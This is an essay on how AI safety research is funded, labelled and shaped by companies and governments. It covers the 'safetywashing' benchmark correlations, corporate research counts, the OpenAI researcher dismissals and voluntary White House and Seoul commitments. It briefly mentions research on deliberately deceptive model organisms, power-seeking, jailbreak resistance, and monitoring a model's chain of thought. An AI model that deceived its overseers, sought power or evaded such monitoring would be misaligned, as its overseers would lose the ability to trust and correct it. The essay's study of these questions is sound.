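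The safety label can also bring equipment and expert help. The Alignment Project can offer advice from the AI Security Institute's researchers, along with enough computing power and commercial model credits for experiments that most universities could not afford. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. OpenAI's fellows receive computing support and mentors from the company, but they cannot use its internal systems, so they get no special access to unreleased models.

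The word "safety" matters less once an application reaches the right funder. The Alignment Project's reviewers judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. Of these, only relevance depends much on how an applicant labels the work. The Challenge Fund required that the research would not happen otherwise, which could even count against a project with broad appeal, because another funder might pay for it.

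A researcher who specialises in safety also depends on a fairly small number of programmes, which can change quickly. In February 2026 the British government announced a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute had told applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Someone whose proposal could also interest a general science funder would have had more options.

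### What changed when governments dropped the word

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a substantive change for researchers who study discrimination by AI systems.

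Alignment researchers did better. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months after it changed its name, and described their subject in terms of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that would not attempt them. Safety researchers had been working on both problems for years, calling them control and alignment.

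The AI Security Institute still used the word "safety" for some grants after dropping it from its own name. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 "Systemic Safety" grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI failures. The government first announced the programme in 2024, before the institute changed its name, so the programme may just have kept its original title. The Alignment Project began after the change, so it is better evidence that the safety work itself continued.

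British ministers also make an economic argument for alignment research. In the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and says that alignment research addresses it directly. The government's partners in the project include Canada's and Australia's AI Safety Institutes, which still have "safety" in their names.

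Fortune (2025) reported in February that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 staff at NIST, the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, and judged that the institute was effectively finished. The institute survived, but in June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* connects the new name with the administration's wider wish to embrace AI's expansion. The administration still instructed the centre to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also told it to oppose foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

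NIST had already told outside scientists who worked with it to make "reducing ideological bias" a priority, and had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Wired first reported the new guidance, which Smith (2025) describes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*. A scientist hoping to work with the institute could easily conclude that those phrases had become a disadvantage, though removing them does not forbid anyone to study the subjects. Smith objects that research on bias is science and that the new wording treats it as politics.

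The consortium through which NIST works with companies and universities had "Safety" in its name until May 2026, when it became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reports that its goals now include innovation and adoption, and that six task groups will work on measuring and evaluating AI. NIST promised that the consortium would "continue some of its previous work", which implies it will drop the rest.

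Both governments, then, kept testing whether AI could help with weapons and cyberattacks after they stopped calling this work safety, so an applicant who studies dangerous capabilities may only need to describe the work in different terms. Research on fairness lost more official support, and applicants who study discrimination may need to find a new funder.

### Safety, security or reliability?

Researchers can honestly describe many projects in several ways. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won an Alignment Project grant to study an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They expect theirs to behave more predictably than existing ones, which could make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether one of their changes makes training faster and improves performance. The same experiments could be the core of a grant application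 on alignment, reliable engineering or cheaper training.

Using the word "safety" openly can help with a safety funder, because evaluators look for a link to the dangers they worry about and may reject a proposal that leaves them to guess at it. Funders sometimes obscure that link themselves with a milder title. *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* asks first for research that characterises and forecasts misalignment in the most advanced systems, but an applicant who read only the title might have proposed a study of how much customers trust chatbots. Similarly, *Funded projects*, from the British research agency ARIA, lists its Safeguarded AI programme under the heading "Trust Everything, Everywhere", though the programme involves specialists in mathematically checking that software does what it should.

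Using another word makes the most sense when the reader dislikes "safety" or takes it to mean something else. An American official may associate it with regulation, and an older computer scientist may still associate it with the kind of talk that researchers once feared would lose them funding. "Security" or "robustness" can also be more exact. If a project protects a model against people who try to trick it, "security research" describes the work to a reviewer more precisely than "safety research" does.

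Critics say relabelling misleads funders, and sometimes it does, because the terms are not synonyms. A reliable system works consistently in ordinary use, a robust one also copes with strange or hostile inputs, and a secure one resists attackers. A misaligned system pursues the wrong goal, and it might perform perfectly in every test until misbehaving would serve that goal. If an agency pays for "reliability" because it wants fewer errors in its software, and the researcher spends the money studying whether models hide dangerous abilities, the agency would have good reason to feel deceived, even if the research was excellent.

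Relabelling seems defensible when the funder would have made the same decision with full knowledge of the experiments. An applicant can make this likely by describing the experiments identically to every funder and changing only the explanation of why they matter. But if everyone relabels, even honestly, officials who never see the word "safety" may conclude that they don't need safety research, even though they already fund it and rely on it under another name.

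More available money increases the opposite temptation, to add "safety" to work that has little to do with it. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. Applicants to his platform initially answer only four questions, so evaluators need other ways to check whether an applicant's description is accurate.

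### Standing among colleagues

There is little evidence on how safety work affects the parts of an academic career other than grants. The best-known survey results concern opinions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted their field to give safety a higher priority, but they could still prefer to hire someone who works on something else.

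The lists of recent grant winners suggest that respected academics are no longer embarrassed by the "safety" label. A Fields medallist, two prominent economists and two Stanford professors have all accepted money for safety or alignment. But they made their names in other subjects and have little to fear from sceptical colleagues, unlike a doctoral student who has published only on safety.

In a more relevant case, SueYeon Chung, an early-career assistant professor of physics and applied mathematics, won funding in 2026 for a project with "AI Safety and Alignment" in its title. Hers was one of ten projects chosen by Harvard's Aramont fund, which supports risky research across the sciences (Harvard Gazette, *Aramont Fellowships give scientists freedom to concentrate on high-risk, high-reward research*, 2026). The fund is not reserved for AI, so the judges had no need to favour those words,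 and they evidently did not reject her for using them. Her project also addresses an old question in neuroscience, how intelligent behaviour arises from patterns of neural activity, which may have helped at least as much.

The effect on a career may depend on the kind of safety research a person does. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) observe in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, suits universities well because it does not require the largest models and produces papers that academics can publish. Some research on defending models against attack is safer to keep private, because a paper could help the attackers. A hiring committee that counts publications would see an interpretability researcher's work but miss much of the work of someone who studies these defences, even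 if the committee had no opinion about safety.

Grant money might influence hiring committees too. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered start-up funding for new university laboratories, including to people still looking for a faculty job. A candidate who brings such a grant costs the department less to hire. Whether departments have hired anyone for that reason is unknown.

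## Does safety funding distort what gets researched?

Funding for AI safety could distort research in at least three ways. Researchers may relabel ordinary capabilities research as safety to qualify for the money. Companies may pay mainly for safety work that also improves their products. And people funded by a developer, or hoping to be, may avoid criticising it. Critics also argue more broadly that fear of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. There is fairly good evidence on which subjects researchers publish about, but much less on what they leave unsaid.

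### Safety scores that track ability

Relabelling is easy when the results of safety research look the same as those of making a better model. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues used models available in 2024 to measure how common this problem was.

They began by giving each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of ability, covering such things as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale. Then they combined each model's results using a set of weights:

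capability score = w₁ × result on test 1 + w₂ × result on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × result on test 12

Principal component analysis combines the 12 test scores into a single score, using the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. A single score is a sensible summary only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and they did. It captured about 71% of the variation across all the tests. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, scored −7.56, and the far larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

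Next, the researchers ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for opposite ones. If four models ranked A, B, C, D on capability and A, B, D, C on safety, the correlation would be 80%. The 12 capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at about that level is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

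In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse. The two calibration figures use accuracy on a general-knowledge test instead of the capability score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Calibration, whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right | 95.5% |
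| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising stronger models | 77.7% |
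| AdvGLUE | Coping with typos and altered wording | 65.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Coping with stronger alterations of wording | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration, by another formula | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated strings of text that unlock harmful answers | −28.4% |
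| Human jailbreaks | Resisting people's tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting tricks devised by another AI model | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

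Ren and his colleagues put the share of safety benchmarks that closely tracked ability and computing power at around half.

Whether a model appears safer can depend on which of the two calibration measures is reported. Both are supposed to measure how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But the Brier score also improves when the model gets more answers right, so across different models it is almost a measure of accuracy. Someone who wanted to present a more accurate model as a safer one could report the Brier score.

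Something similar has happened with BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to answer, and a biased model guesses from stereotypes. A companion set supplies the missing information, so a model only has to read carefully. Scores on the companion set correlated with capability at 76.8%. The paper criticises Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a safety result, although BBQ's makers had presented the companion set as a point of comparison.

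A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for comparing training methods on the same model. If one method gives a better Brier score, the improvement may well be in calibration. Problems arise when people compare different models, and the paper argues that informal rules against doing so tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular. A low correlation is also not enough to show that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test could correlate with nothing.

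The figures also come from 2024 models, and the paper gives a reason to expect them to change. ANLI may once have measured something distinct from capability, when its sentences fooled the best models, but by 2024 it no longer did. The method will still be useful after the figures are out of date, and the researchers recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

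### Do researchers relabel their work?

*Safetywashing* suggests three reasons capabilities research gets labeled as safety research: a safety team or well-known safety researcher did the work, companies want good publicity, and applicants want grants. These explanations are plausible, but the study measured benchmarks and did not examine grant applications.

A later and much larger count indirectly tests whether researchers relabel their work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. The steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024.

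Silva also used the model to classify whether safety was a real goal of each paper or a side note. This step removed 31% of the papers that had passed a first screening as safety work, compared with 19% for ethics. The higher figure is weak evidence that researchers were labeling unrelated work as safety, because Silva had deliberately set the first screening to let doubtful cases through. The trend over time is more informative. Silva found that safety became a more central goal of the papers as their number grew. If researchers had mostly been adding a fashionable word to unrelated work, papers with safety as a side note should have become more common.

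This is only mildly reassuring. The model read titles and abstracts, where a researcher who wanted to relabel a paper would take the most care. A researcher can also sincerely pursue safety while using one of the benchmarks at the top of the table.

### What companies choose to study

A company that funds its own safety research can choose problems whose solutions also help it sell a product, without mislabeling any of the work. Delaney and colleagues looked for this pattern in papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and sorted each into the best-fitting category. They also considered what each kind of work would do for a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models.

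| Topic | Papers | What a company stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the human feedback used in training | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps better model designs |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures and access to higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators, and a say in what the tests look like |
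| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little, since curbing them may make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design, such as mathematical proofs of safety | 2 | Little while present methods keep working |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help in complying with privacy law |
| Model organisms, built to misbehave so that people can study them | 1 | Little, with a risk of alarming the public and regulators |
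| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, though blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little at the time |

The clearest overlap between safety research and commercial interest is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they like. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it turned out to be a large part of what makes chatbots pleasant to use. Even within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to focus on methods that bring quick benefits and to do less on speculative ones, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

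Delaney and colleagues named three topics that companies had little reason to pursue then or later: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. The research on a deliberately deceptive Claude that Evan Hubinger planned in 2023 is an example of the first. Such work produces evidence that a company's own kind of product can deceive people, and a court might later treat that evidence as proof that the company knew of the danger. Anthropic did the work anyway, so commercial incentives do not fully determine what gets researched. Most of the interpretability papers also came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the company's history and values may explain this better than profit does.

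The count excludes research the companies kept private, which may include much of their work on robustness, so a low number does not necessarily mean they neglected a topic.

A newer count covers more organisations and uses a broader definition of safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The papers, dated up to March 2025, came from six American universities and five companies (the earlier three plus Meta and Microsoft). The companies' research concentrated on training models to behave and testing them before release. Only about 4% of their generative AI papers dealt with risks that appear once a product is in use, such as medical and financial errors, misinformation or manipulation. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or people's attachment to them, although families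 were already suing Character.ai over harm to teenagers.

Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the earlier mapping, and blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that sees the model itself as the source of danger. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and have a strong incentive not to publish embarrassing findings. But universities, which had no product to protect, did only slightly better, at 6%. This must be partly because outsiders cannot get the records, and perhaps also because such studies are slow and hard to publish. The keyword searches used to calculate these percentages would also have missed papers that used other terms.

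Silva's figures suggest that academic habit also shapes what gets researched. Interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training them to behave accounted for 72% of the safety papers at the conferences. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk produced 28 papers out of 2,182, or 1.3%. These subjects address the dangers that donors most often give as their reason for funding the field. The conference count understates this work because companies and evaluators such as METR usually publish it as reports. Still, a donor who funds "safety" in general and expects research on catastrophe may mostly get research that suits a machine-learning conference.

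### Does Anthropic's money discourage criticism?

A financial tie can also affect what researchers say about the companies. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claimed that Anthropic's leaders had built most of the organisations in AI safety and were "roughly" their "sole funder". It argued that researchers therefore hold back from criticising Anthropic for fear of losing grants or jobs. It predicted that the problem would grow once the founders start giving away the 80% of their shares they have pledged. The Center had just led a public statement protesting against the company, so it was a party to the dispute.

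AI safety research has several funders, so the claim about a sole funder is wrong if taken literally. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune, and the British government, Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI also pay for safety research. The looser claim that much of the money is connected to Anthropic's success is better supported. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that he and Tuna moved a stake of up to 0.8% of the company into a nonprofit vehicle, which would have been worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

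In the report that Protos describes, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that these ties compromise METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models and has received money from the same circle of donors. Protos did not verify the allegation. METR says it takes no payment from AI developers, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

Jaan Tallinn is also an Anthropic investor and a safety donor. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily find other investors, so his refusal would not have stopped them. He may be right that Anthropic would have grown without him, but his argument does not address how his investment affects the people he funds, who know that his wealth depends partly on the company.

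If this funding discouraged criticism, the organisations closest to it should criticise the least. METR is a good test. After faulting Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it questioned the company's methods again in October, while agreeing that the risk was low, as thezvi reports. A sceptic could say that METR disputes Anthropic's reasoning but avoids challenging its conclusion. However, an honest evaluator would write the same thing if the reasoning was poor and the risk was low.

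Others have criticized Anthropic more harshly. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of grievances, including the company's heavy spending on automating AI research, its weakened scaling policy, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Dario Amodei answered him at length. SaferAI has marked the company down twice. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

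So people do criticize Anthropic, including some who might want its founders' money. We can't tell from these examples how many others kept quiet, because a researcher who decides not to write a critical post leaves no trace. The Center for AI Safety also offers another explanation for the mild criticism it complains of, which is that many people in the field assume Anthropic is the most responsible developer. People who believe that would criticize the company less even if they weren't afraid of it.

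Donors can also make a field friendlier to them without pressuring anyone, by funding people who already agree with them. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Anthropic wants such rules too. The group doesn't need to change its views to keep the funding, but the views Anthropic shares now have more money behind them than those it doesn't. I expect the founders' donations to have most of their influence through the choice of recipients.

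### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees depend on a developer more directly than grant recipients do. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company on safety. Korbak was its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was campaigning for developers to keep their models' "chain of thought" readable. This is the set of notes a model writes while working through a problem, and people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower development.

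Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the METR investigation, and asked to see the employees' Signal messages to him, some of which had been set to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three employees.

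OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It has not said publicly what that further breach was. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agrees with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping advanced models open to monitoring.

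The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company gave its reason for firing him only verbally. He said the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

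Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence OpenAI is withholding. A company may have good reason to dismiss people over confidential designs, and it may also welcome that reason when the people are troublesome. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors.

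The dismissals affect other staff regardless of who is right. The three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired has reason to avoid all similar ones, including those that outside evaluators rely on.

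### Extinction and present harms

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance or fraud have long complained that talk of extinction crowds out their subjects. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Khlaaf similarly says that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors.

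*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, on whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Most of the 10,800 participants were American and the rest were British. They saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

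People who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. No such drop appeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

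This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that a reader frightened by one danger forgets the other. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can give both dangers high ratings, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one cannot spend the same money on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

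Silva's count offers a little evidence on whether safety research has crowded out ethics research. Ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of all papers, whereas crowding out should have made them scarcer. But at the machine-learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish, ethics' share fell to 4.2% in 2025, while safety's reached 6.4%. The count can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster without safety research.

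Silva's main complaint is that the word "safety" usually leaves out harm to people or social groups. Only 11% of safety papers mention such harm, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. This is partly because Silva's definitions class most research on social bias as ethics, so Silva also checked the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Just 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

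Some of those papers report harm from safety measures themselves. In their results, filters for toxic language, and even training meant to align models, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. Because these papers were published as ethics research, a safety team that reads only safety papers could miss evidence about the side effects of its own methods. This seems to me the most practical form of the distraction charge, and it applies even if extinction is a serious risk.

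### Useful overlap and other funders

Overlap between safety and capability can be an advantage, because a company will adopt a safety method that improves its product even if no law or campaign forces it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread quickly for that reason. A method that makes a model safer but less useful may never be used.

*Safetywashing* argues that donors don't need to fund work on problems that will shrink as models improve or that companies will solve to please customers. Their money would do more good on problems that persist or get worse. Delaney and colleagues likewise warn funders against duplicating what companies will do anyway. This reasoning seems right for grant-makers, but it doesn't make work on the other problems fake, and someone still has to do it.

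Another reply is that every funder shapes a field. The British government also steered research when it decided to leave bias out of its AI Security Institute's work. Critics of the companies have backers with preferences too. Strauss and colleagues thank three foundations, and Silva's work came out of a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. This funding alone does not show that their figures are wrong.

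It matters more whether a researcher rejected by one funder can turn to another with different interests. Donors who all own Anthropic shares offer less variety than one would expect from their number. Some funders do fill the gaps that companies leave. ARIA, the British research agency, has put £59 million into mathematically guaranteed safety, one of the three topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on another of the three, interactions between AI systems, though its board included Dario Amodei in 2024.

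## Do governments reward developers that commit to safety?

A frontier developer cannot easily avoid the governments of its largest markets, so it has good reason to want their goodwill. Since 2023, governments have obtained three main sets of voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. Companies that signed have gained access to officials and, in Europe, an easier way to show that they comply with the law, but those that refused have suffered little visible harm so far.

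### How a promise could earn official favour

Officials who write rules for a new technology need to know what is feasible. A company that already tests its models and publishes its methods can offer them a working example, and if they copy it, the company's rivals have to adapt to its methods. But officials also consult companies simply because they are large. When the White House discussed frontier rules with developers in August 2026, it invited Meta and Nvidia as well as Anthropic, so an invitation is weak evidence that a company was rewarded for its caution.

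A safety commitment can also make it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law. If a regulator accepts an agreed code as a way of complying, signatories can cite their adherence to the code, while other companies have to build their own case.

Trust matters most after an accident. An official who has seen a developer's safety plans may be more willing to believe that the developer made an honest mistake. The plans could also count against the developer, because they show that it knew about the danger and promised to prevent it.

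Safety commitments might benefit developers most by delaying or weakening binding law, if legislators conclude that the industry is dealing with the problem itself. Every developer would share this benefit, including any that promised nothing. Companies that want to hold off a law therefore have a reason to get their competitors to make commitments too.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

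The companies made eight promises. They would test their models for dangerous abilities by having people attack them, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

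The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, described the promises to Fox Business as safeguards while Congress worked out a law, and "not a permanent solution". Three years later, OpenAI was still publishing proposals for a federal framework.

Signing the voluntary commitments did not exempt developers from regulation. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order with binding requirements for developers of the largest models. His successor rescinded the order but left the commitments in place.

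The signatories kept close contact with the administration. TechTarget reported in 2024 that, with Congress stalled, the White House still relied on guidance from large technology companies. It met with them about AI infrastructure and set up a task force on data centres. But the companies build most of the data centres, so the White House would probably have consulted them about infrastructure even if they had not signed the commitments. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi thought the commitments were too vague to ensure safety, and said it would be laughable to rely on voluntary promises from drug companies in the same way.

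xAI was not among the 16 signatories. It still took part in the White House accord of September 2026 alongside companies that had signed three years earlier, under a different president.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the original wording of the eight commitments. For example, it split the promise to protect model weights into cybersecurity, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator.

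Two of the researchers separately judged each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two agreed 75.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if each had said yes at random half the time, so the vague wording left a good deal to judgement.

The average score was 53.3%, and no company met every indicator. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

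| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
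| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% as printed, but probably 50% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The doubt about Adobe arises because the paper's published averages match the individual scores only if one of the September signatories met four more indicators than the text reports. Adobe's place in the list suggests that it is that signatory.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored 66.7%. The abstract gives the average as 17%, but the results section gives it as 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because even if all five companies that scored above zero had scored 66.7%, the average for all 16 would be below 21%.

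Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, with an average of 34.4% and eight companies at zero. A wish to keep security arrangements secret does not so easily explain this result, because a reward for finding flaws works only if the people who might find them know about it.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Their attack tests were also the only ones to cover every danger named in the commitments.

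These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated content, partly because the half that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%.

The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the second group. Companies that were already more careful may have signed first, but the first group also included most of the largest developers, which publish far more documents for a researcher to find.

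The White House had no system for checking whether companies kept their promises. Apple met four indicators and OpenAI met 25, yet both could call themselves signatories. A government that does not know who kept a promise can reward companies only for making it, which encourages empty promises. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments tailored to each company's business, with a public report after six months on what the company has done.

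### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would also define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included xAI and companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

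The deadline had some effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Wildeford reported that around the time of the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 released frameworks, xAI produced a risk management framework and Google DeepMind updated its own. But METR counted only twelve such policies in 2025, so its count left out at least four of the original signatories.

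Developers received no legal privilege for signing the Seoul safety commitments and no penalty for missing the deadline. The main benefit came later, when California and the European Union began to require written safety plans, which many signatories already had.

Wildeford thinks safety rules normally start as voluntary standards and later become law. Airlines, for example, adopted technical standards voluntarily before American regulators required similar ones. Voluntary use shows which practices work, and legislators can then impose them on companies that haven't adopted them. He doubts there will be as much time for this with AI as there was with aviation, because AI changes faster and a single failure could do much more harm.

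### The European code of practice

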